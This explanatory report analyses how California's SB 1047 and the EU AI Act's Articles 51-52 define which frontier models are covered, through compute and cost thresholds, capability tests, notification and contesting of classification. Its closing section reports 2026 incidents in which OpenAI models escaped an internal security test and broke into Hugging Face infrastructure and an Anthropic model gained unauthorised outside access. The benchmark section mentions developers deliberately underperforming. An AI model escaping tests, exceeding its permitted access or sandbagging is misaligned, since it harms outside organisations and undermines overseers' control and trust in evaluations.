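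One objection was that the exemption confusingly asked developers to assess a model "before it exists". The committee quoted the Chamber of Commerce, which called this a catch-22 because a developer couldn't establish that a model was safe without training it, and couldn't train it without establishing that it was safe. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee had answered this objection in the spring. The bill required developers to determine whether they could clear a model, and a developer that couldn't was still allowed to train it with safeguards. The objection was even weaker by June, when the early assessment was optional and developers had a second chance after training. Still, few developers could have used the exemption before training, and the Senate committee expected most of them to be unable to.

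The Assembly committee's other reason was that the bill treated advanced models as "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold", so it made little sense to exempt some of them. This doesn't fit Wiener's earlier explanation that the threshold showed when to start testing. If testing is meant to identify which models are dangerous, it makes sense to exempt the others.

A better argument for removing the exemption was that a company that had spent $100 million on a model would have had a large financial interest in finding it harmless. The committee touched on this when it described the exemption as a way for developers to "self-certify", and the Future of Life Institute had already objected to large companies "grading their own homework". Under the committee's amendments, every covered developer had to assess its model's risks, and from 2028 an outside auditor had to certify its compliance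 before release.

The drawback was that a developer could no longer escape the duties by showing that its model was harmless. The committee recognised that this might become a problem. It suggested that in five years models trained with 10²⁶ operations might be completely harmless, and that it might make no sense to test them rigorously when models a thousand times larger existed. Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute limits from 2027. Changing the limits could exempt a whole class of models, but not an individual model.

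The Division could not change the $100 million figure, which the committee presented as a reassurance to small developers. In the same analysis, the committee acknowledged that the Legislature might have to pass another law if the cost of 10²⁶ operations fell below $100 million and models of that size turned out to be widely capable of causing critical harms. It chose to leave this gap to future legislators more than three months before Newsom's veto.

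### What happened to "hazardous capability"

The June amendments also removed the term "hazardous capability". The bill had used it alongside "critical harm", which it defined as one of the harms on the hazardous-capability list. The committee kept "critical harm" and rewrote the bill's duties in terms of the risk that a model would cause or enable such harm.

This change was partly cleanup, but it also removed the old comparison with what people could do without a covered model. The committee thought the comparison created a loophole. In its example, the bill might not apply to a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Wiener and the sponsors said the comparison was meant only to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced it with an exclusion for publicly accessible information.

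That was also imperfect, as the committee admitted. Information might be online only because another advanced AI model had produced it. And "publicly accessible" could cover almost anything in a scientific journal, even if finding and understanding it takes years of training. The August amendments narrowed the exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. The resulting harm would count, even though each paper was public.

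### Who is responsible for a modified model?

A rule that covers only original models isn't enough if anyone can modify one, and the bill's treatment of modified models changed several times. At first, it counted any modified copy as a "derivative" of the original, however much extra training the copy had received. Taken literally, this could have made the original developer responsible for someone else's much larger training run. A company could also have avoided the bill by taking a small model, training it ten times longer and calling the result a derivative.

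The June 5 text therefore stopped treating a model as a derivative if its fine-tuning took more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. Two weeks later, the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the original developer would remain responsible.

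The committee doubted its own compute limit for modifications, because it wasn't sure an original developer could answer for changes involving nearly a third as much compute as the minimum for a covered model. It also noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A dangerous modification could therefore use far too little compute to reach any plausible limit.

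In August, legislators added a cost condition for fine-tuning too. Fine-tuning would create a new covered model only if it also cost more than $10 million, and no agency could change that figure. Calvin presented this as permanent protection for the open-source community, because people who spent less on fine-tuning would never have duties under the bill. At Heim and Koessler's prices, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $21 million, so the $10 million condition would initially have made no difference. It would have mattered only if the price of computing fell by more than half or the state lowered the compute threshold.

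The bill's final text may also have contained a mistake, because it attached the $10 million figure to the definition of a derivative as well. On one reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so nobody would have been responsible for it. The Legislature can't have intended that, and a court might well have read the text differently.

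### The August amendments and the final text

Critics still objected to the bill after the June changes. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that developers of large, expensive models would risk criminal liability by signing a statement that depended on an ambiguous definition of critical harm. The statement would effectively be a prediction about every possible use of the model, with no time limit.

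The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury. They also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would no longer have to specify their tests before training, but would have to record the tests and results before release. Calvin explained that testing is often iterative, so a developer may not know in advance which tests it will need.

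Another change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. This moved the standard from the developer's conclusions, such as that a model won't enable a critical harm, to its conduct, meaning whether it took the precautions a reasonable person would have taken. Under the final text, a developer could be wrong about its model's abilities and still have complied.

Capability still mattered in two parts of the bill. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", and couldn't have released it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would do so. The Government Operations Agency would also have had to update the compute thresholds every year from 2027, so that they applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. Evidence about dangerous abilities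 could therefore have changed which models were covered for all developers, but only through the compute thresholds, and only for models that also exceeded the cost thresholds.

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 30–9 the next day. CalMatters (2024) described the bill's scope using only two cost figures, $100 million to train a model and $10 million to modify one.

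### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that he raised concerns about which models it applied to. In his veto message, he faulted it for covering only the largest and costliest models.

This accurately describes the bill sent to him. A model that took 10²⁷ operations but cost $90 million would have been exempt, no matter how dangerous it was. It would have stayed exempt however far the Government Operations Agency lowered the compute limit. As computing became cheaper, more such models would have been exempt.

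Newsom's description doesn't fit the bill that the Senate originally passed, by 32 votes to 1 on May 21. That version still had the benchmark condition, so it would have covered a cheaper model that performed as well as a large one from 2024, which addresses at least part of his objection. Wiener dropped the condition two weeks later, after industry groups complained about the bill's scope and clarity. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had wanted more certainty about which models the bill covered, but had also argued that by "equating model size to risk" the bill would miss small models that were more dangerous than large ones. The June amendment largely met the first complaint but made the second problem worse.

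Restoring the benchmark condition wouldn't have fully answered Newsom's objection either. Every version of the bill selected models by their compute, cost or general ability, so none would have covered a small biology model that was dangerous only in its own field. SB 1047 adopted the general compute threshold from Biden's order but not the much lower one for biological models.

To cover such a model because of what it could do, the bill would have had to make hazardous capability a trigger by itself. Every developer, however small, would then have needed a way to tell whether its model had such a capability. That would have been much harder on startups than the benchmark condition they had already objected to. The bill could instead have required a simple preliminary screen for models in a few dangerous fields and full testing only for those that failed it, but none of the versions from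 February to August tried this. In SB 53, California's later bill on the subject, legislators let developers set their own capability thresholds.

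## The EU AI Act's test of high-impact capabilities

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, puts its heaviest model-level duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks the models pose, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

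The legal test is capability, and compute serves as evidence of it. The EU has kept the kind of comparison with leading models that California's legislators removed from SB 1047, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has not yet specified how to make that comparison.

### What Articles 3 and 51 require

A model must first be general-purpose, which means it can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. But a model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, and neither is one that only models the weather. By the same reasoning, a model that could only design proteins wouldn't be general-purpose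 either, however dangerous it was.

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities "match or exceed" the level "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 3(65), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the models.

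Article 51 turns these definitions into a trigger:

- **Article 51(1)(a)** puts a model in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, which someone must evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".
- **Article 51(1)(b)** lets the Commission add a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in Annex XIII.
- **Article 51(2)** creates the presumption above 10²⁵ operations, counting all the compute used for training.
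- **Article 51(3)** tells the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the technology. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Commission adopts itself.

Under the AI Act, a model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legislators assumed that the most capable models are the risky ones, and their test does not include a list of specific harms like those in Biden's order and SB 1047.

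Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a model should have to pose a systemic risk, as Article 3(65) defines it, as well as have high-impact capabilities. Otherwise, they argue, a leading model would qualify even if it posed no such risk. The Commission places a model in the systemic-risk class as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, but allows for exceptions, which a developer can argue for when it notifies the Commission of its model.

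### How negotiators arrived at the mix

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later made changes that included the chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They reached a final agreement in December 2023, soon after Biden signed his order.

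An earlier draft, available as Algolia's *Article 52a*, already combined high-impact capabilities, a Commission decision, the 10²⁵ presumption and the power to change the thresholds. The final version added the reference to Annex XIII. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, describe the compute figure as an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. The EU could thus apply a compute rule at once and add a proper test of capability later.

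The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations was a tenth of Biden's. Heim and Koessler estimated that the chip time for that many operations would cost only about $7 million, so the presumption of high-impact capabilities was always likely to cover more than a handful of companies as spending on AI grew.

### A bar that rises

Because Article 3(64) compares models with each other, the standard rises as the best models improve. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the level to change over time and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". In an earlier Q&A, it linked systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

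A relative test has the advantage of always covering the best models, even if nobody can say in advance what they will be able to do. The Act's test also works better than the Frontier Model Forum's definition if progress stalls, because more and more models would "match" the leaders and the class of covered models would grow.

The disadvantage is that a model's danger doesn't depend on how it compares with other models. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, it can still do so after a competitor releases a better one.

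The definition also leaves at least three things open:

- It gives no number for the "most advanced" models. The group could be the top two or the top twenty, and the bar depends on its weakest member.
- It doesn't specify which capabilities must match. A model might equal the best at programming and be mediocre at everything else.
- It doesn't identify whose capabilities count as "recorded". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release, so a company's unreleased models probably don't raise the bar for everyone else.

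### A 2025 model in late 2026

Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and released it in September 2025. It matched the best models of the time, but by December 2026 it is well behind the best models then available. Nobody has changed it since release.

In 2025 the model was over the compute threshold, so the Act presumed that it had high-impact capabilities, and it did have them.

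By December 2026 the provisions support different conclusions about whether the model is still in the class. Article 51(1)(a) applies to a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, and this model no longer matches the most advanced ones, which suggests that it has left the class. But its training compute is still 3 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, so the presumption still applies. A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which then compares the model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". This developer notified in 2025, when such a challenge would have failed. The guidelines provide for later reassessment only where the Commission itself has designated a model.

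Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether the company has to keep complying. Doing so is the safest course, especially since the Commission expects developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life.

If a second company released an equally capable model in December 2026, also trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the presumption would apply to it too. But this company could point to the much better models already available and would have a good chance of getting an exemption. Two equally capable models would then carry different duties because their developers notified the Commission at different times. If a third company had matched the best models of 2025 with only 9 × 10²⁴ operations, its model would have been in the class on capability alone, and by late 2026 there would be no grounds for keeping it there.

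Hacker and colleagues would avoid these results by treating "most advanced" as a more or less fixed level, such as that of the leading models in August 2024. They point out that a model's users and its potential for harm stay the same when a competitor overtakes it. Developers tend to do less safety work on their older models, so a level that rises with each new leading model could free an older one from regulation just as it becomes more dangerous. They add that a rising level makes the compute threshold nearly obsolete, because a model could exceed the threshold and still escape regulation by not being among the best.

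Their points about danger are good reasons for legislators to write a fixed standard, but they are less convincing as an interpretation of the current law, which contains no reference date. The point about compute is overstated, since the developer must still prove its case under a presumption, and the Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A bar set at the level of August 2024 would already cover a great many ordinary models if frontier abilities reach personal computers in less than a year, as Epoch AI found.

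Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission's guidelines reject their interpretation. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Why compute does nearly all the work

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption, so a model trained with much less can in principle be in the class. If a small company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, perhaps by distilling a stronger one, and it turned out to be as capable as the best models, it would belong to the class from that moment under Article 51(1)(a).

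The company would have trouble finding this out. The Act requires "appropriate" tools and benchmarks, and the Commission's guidelines leave it to delegated acts to specify them. Without such an act there is no official list of benchmarks and no passing score.

The company wouldn't have to notify anyone either. A developer must notify the Commission when its model meets a requirement that leads to the presumption. The Commission explains in a footnote to its guidelines that, without a delegated act, only two such requirements exist: the 10²⁵ threshold and a separate compute threshold for those who modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A highly capable model trained with less compute could therefore be in the class without its developer or the Commission realising it. The Commission could designate the model on its own initiative, but would first have to notice it.

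Capability matters more above the threshold, because a developer contesting the presumption can submit benchmark results, or forecast results if the model isn't finished. But the developer has to guess which benchmarks the Commission will find persuasive and which models it will use for comparison.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

The Commission asked outside experts to study how a capability test might work, and its science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published their six studies. The experts also gave advice for the guidelines. The studies don't represent the Commission's position.

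The most relevant is by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Their method combines several benchmark results into one score:

1. The regulator collects the results of many models on the same benchmarks. The illustration in the study uses 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark) and HumanEval (programming).
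2. It puts the results on a common scale and applies principal component analysis. This statistical technique finds the weighted combination of results that best captures how the models differ. In the illustration, one combination accounts for 69% of the variation, and the study treats it as a measure of general capability.
3. It picks a reference model that it considers borderline. That model's score becomes the threshold.

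In the illustration, the regulator calculates a model's score from four benchmark results, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. It multiplies the MMLU-Pro result by 2.60, the GPQA-diamond result by 3.27, the MATH-level-5 result by 2.30 and the HumanEval result by 1.98, then adds the products and subtracts 5.25.

The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gives a threshold of 0.99. These are some of the results:

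| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| o1-preview | 81.3% | 71.7% | 73.0% | 95.1% | 2.79 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

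Nine of the 33 models reach the threshold, including GPT-4o itself. Mistral Large misses it by 0.05 and would have reached it with a GPQA-diamond score about 1.6 percentage points higher. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by adding random errors to the results, typically of 2.5 points or more, and by leaving out benchmarks and models. The ranking usually changed little, but a borderline model such as Mistral Large could cross the threshold even when the overall ranking is stable.

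DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from last, below a small version of the much older Llama 2. It repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer. The study describes this as a failure of elicitation and its figures as a proof of concept. If a law relied on such a test, the same mistake could exempt a very capable model.

The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. If the regulator chose o1-preview instead of GPT-4o, only two of the 33 models would qualify. The study leaves this choice to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk. It used GPT-4o as an arbitrary example for February 2025, and suggested that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July. The weights come out almost equal, so a plain average of the four results would probably work nearly as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a similar version for regulators who want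 something easier to explain.

The proposed testing would run in stages to keep costs down. For example, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would go no further, and only models that also do well enough on the science and mathematics questions would go on to the full set, which includes tests of models working as agents on software and machine-learning tasks. If a developer deliberately got a poor result and the regulator did substantially better with the same method, the regulator's result would count.

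They recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Some updating is unavoidable, since they already suspected that HumanEval had become too easy to separate the leading models. They accept that models would drop out of the class as the threshold rose. This would resolve the case of the 2025 model, which would lose its status once an update raised the threshold above its score.

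Developers would at least have a published formula, but the threshold could change twice during a year spent building a model. They also couldn't run the benchmarks until the model was finished, and Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that predicting capabilities before training remains difficult. Developers would still have to rely on compute for early warning.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another study in the collection, examines whether a model is general-purpose. A similarly titled paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes measuring four broad areas of ability, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combining the results into one measure of generality. This measure could eventually replace the Commission's rule of thumb of 10²³ operations, but it wouldn't identify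 the most advanced models.

### No delegated act so far

The Commission has for some time been considering a change to the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

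An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 and gave "systemic-risk criteria" a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether this ruled the criteria out for the year. The Commission therefore seemed more likely to change the threshold than to add a working capability test. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. A presumption that covers that many models is a poor guide to which are the most advanced.

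The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated July 8, amended the AI Act to simplify it but left unchanged Article 51, which sets the test, and the definitions in Article 3(64) and 3(65). It also preserved the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Article 51(3). That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

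The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 27, 2026, still has the original threshold and marks no amendments. There was no public sign by early December that the Commission had adopted or formally proposed a delegated act. The Commission had been able to enforce the duties, including with fines, since August 2, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

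## Notifying the European Commission and contesting the classification

The EU's system depends on developers to report their own models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model's training compute passes, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. In the same notification, the developer can argue that the model should not be classified as systemic-risk. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, but the compute figure and most of the evidence come from the developer.

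### Estimating compute before training

Article 52(1) requires the developer to notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission asks them in its guidelines to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins.

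If the estimate is above 10²⁵ operations, the two-week notification period starts when the developer makes the estimate, even though the model doesn't exist yet. If it is lower, the developer should track the model's actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life, including after release, and notify the Commission if the total will pass the threshold.

The notification gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how the developer arrived at it. Developers can use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. One option is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed in use. For many language models there is a shortcut:

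training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and would overstate the compute of a model that uses only some.

Developers also need to know which computation to include. The guidelines' general rule is to count everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, but they make several exceptions:

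| Counts toward the threshold | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating training data that the developer keeps private | Generating training data that anyone can access |
| Training any earlier weights that the developer builds into the model | Training the teacher model in distillation |
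| | Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

The exception for teacher models settles the question about distillation that Epoch AI left open, at least in the EU. A developer that trains a student model on a teacher's private outputs counts the compute used to produce those outputs, but not the compute used to train the teacher, which is usually much larger. The developer of a very capable distilled model may therefore not have to notify the Commission.

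### Two worked examples

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters (2 × 10¹¹) and intends to train it on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³):

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is well above the threshold. Even if the true total were 30% lower, it would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company that settled on this plan on March 1 would have to notify the Commission by March 15. The training run would take about six weeks on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the rate used in one of the guidelines' examples. The Commission would therefore hear about the model roughly a month before the run finished, even if training began on March 1.

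A second company plans a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 12 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10¹³):

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

If the true total were 30% higher, it would still be 9.4 × 10²⁴, so the company doesn't notify. Months later, it decides to improve the model with reinforcement learning that will take another 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines treat later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the company adds this to its original estimate and gets 1.02 × 10²⁵.

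The model will cross the threshold when the extra training is about 93% complete, but the two weeks for notifying the Commission start when the company knows this will happen, probably the day it approves the extra training. If the company had planned the reinforcement learning from the beginning, it would have had to include that training in its first estimate and notify the Commission before pre-training.

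The second company's total is also close to the threshold that a model has to exceed: to two significant figures, both are 1.0 × 10²⁵. Another engineer could use different assumptions, arrive at 9 × 10²⁴, and still be within the 30% margin. A developer this close therefore has some choice about whether its model exceeds the threshold.

If a different company did the extra training, the guidelines would probably make it the provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, and here it uses about 42%. The guidelines also count the compute used to train any weights a developer builds on, so the new company's total would still be 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

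The rule is stricter for modifying a model that is already in the systemic-risk class. Anyone who uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it must notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. For the first company's model, that would take more than 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold instead.

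### Arguing that a model doesn't belong in the class

Article 52(2) lets a developer argue that, "exceptionally", its model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the threshold. The developer can try to show either that the model doesn't have high-impact capabilities, meaning that it falls short of the most advanced models, or that it has them but still presents no systemic risk.

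A developer that wants to rebut the presumption about its model's capabilities bears the burden of proof. Its arguments must be well supported and must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so raising a modest doubt isn't enough. Under the guidelines, it should submit whatever benchmark results it has, or forecasts if it hasn't finished training the model. It could make a forecast by training several smaller versions of the model, measuring how their scores rise with compute, and extending the trend to the planned size. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, such as its architecture and training data, the tools it will use, and how much text it can take in at once.

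Developers have little time to assemble this evidence because, under the Act, they present their arguments with the notification, which is due within two weeks. A company that expects to contest its status needs to start on the evidence while it is still planning the model, when forecasts may be all it has. The second company in the examples would be better off, because it could test the model it had already trained and forecast only the effect of the additional reinforcement learning.

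The guidelines give no example of a highly capable model that presents no systemic risk, but they do say that a developer can't get its model out of the class by pointing to safeguards it has built or plans to build. The Commission reasons that such a model still poses risks, which someone must keep assessing and reducing. Executive Order 14110 took the same approach. It makes particular sense in the EU, where developers of models in the class must maintain safeguards. If promising safeguards were enough to leave the class, a developer could make that promise and escape the legal duty to keep them in place.

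Under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects arguments that the developer hasn't sufficiently substantiated, and the model then counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The Commission must hear the developer before rejecting its arguments. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to give the developer a draft of the decision in advance and access to its file, except for other parties' confidential information. It must also give reasons for its final decision, which would help a developer that wanted to challenge the decision in court.

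The developer's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for the class. The European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines equates meeting that condition with passing the compute threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the developer. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision, so a developer with a good case might still have to evaluate and secure its model for months.

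Notifying early can reduce this problem. According to the FAQ, the first company's duties would begin when its model passed 10²⁵ operations, about 23 days into the six-week run. If the company notified the Commission well before training and received a quick answer, it might never have to meet those duties. The second company would have less opportunity to notify early if it started the extra training immediately after approving it.

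A successful argument isn't necessarily final either. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision are going to change substantially, or if it learns that it gave the Commission substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Suppose the second company forecast that its model would still be well behind the leaders after reinforcement learning, and the Commission agreed. If the training worked much better than expected, the company would have to report this, and the model could be placed in the class after all.

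This is a sensible way to handle forecasts, because it does not assume they are reliable. But the developer's exemption then depends on how its model turns out, and the developer must itself report the result that would end the exemption.

### What happens if a developer doesn't notify

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine would be three-quarters of its annual turnover, although the Commission has to take the circumstances into account.

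Failing to notify the Commission doesn't postpone a developer's other duties. The Commission can designate the model on its own initiative, and the duties then apply from when the model entered the class rather than from when the Commission found out. If the Commission took a year to find out, the developer might also have gone a year without the required evaluations and security measures.

The duty to notify has applied since August 2, 2025. Companies that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model for release in the EU on that date had two weeks to report it. But the Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2, 2026. Until then, according to the FAQ, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) would treat companies that had signed the EU's code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they hadn't yet carried out all its commitments.

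Little is publicly known about developers' notifications. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. This makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a model is missing from the Commission's records.

The Commission has limited means of noticing it too, because the Commission relies on the compute figures that developers report, as Ansari found. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results.

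An incident in 2026 illustrates their point, although it involved a different duty, reporting serious incidents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the "RubyGems" security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be, so OpenAI may not have had to file a report. But the same weakness would affect compute notifications, and a large training run attracts much less outside attention than a security breach.

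### The information requests of August 2026

Once it had its enforcement powers, the AI Office could require developers to answer questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have had some view of which developers had such models, whether from their notifications or from its own inquiries.

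Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests suggest that the AI Office now expects developers to have checked for themselves whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but didn't name them. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission hadn't written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies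 how they comply with copyright rules.

These questions mostly concern how developers manage risk, and the published accounts don't mention any questions about how developers calculated their compute. The Commission could ask about that too. If a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second and fine the company if it doesn't answer. The Commission can use these requests to check a suspicious figure, but it has to know which company to ask.

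The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel. These may be more useful for finding missing notifications, because a company's engineers know the size of its training runs. Businesses that build products on a model are less likely to know its training compute, but they may notice that it is unusually capable.

### Models that a company uses but doesn't release

The notification rules work best for a company that intends to sell its model. It is less clear whether they apply to internal deployment, in which a company makes a model available only to its own staff, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question. Internal use can last a long time even when a company plans a release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A company could also keep its best model internal permanently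 and use it to develop the next one.

The AI Act's duties fall on a company that places a model on the EU market. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets this to include using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

A company that used a private model to screen job applicants in Germany would probably meet this test. It is much less clear whether a company would meet it by using a private model to help train its next public model. The company is using the private model to make a product, but it could argue that the model isn't "essential" because its researchers could have done the same work more slowly. That argument gets weaker as AI does more of the research.

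However, two exemptions limit the Act's scope. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. The word "sole" narrows this considerably, since a model that the company's legal department also uses wouldn't seem to qualify. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exemption is potentially broader, because most of what a company does with an unreleased model could fall under one of those three activities.

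Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical problem. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Lawyers objected that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

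The Commission may disagree. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies.

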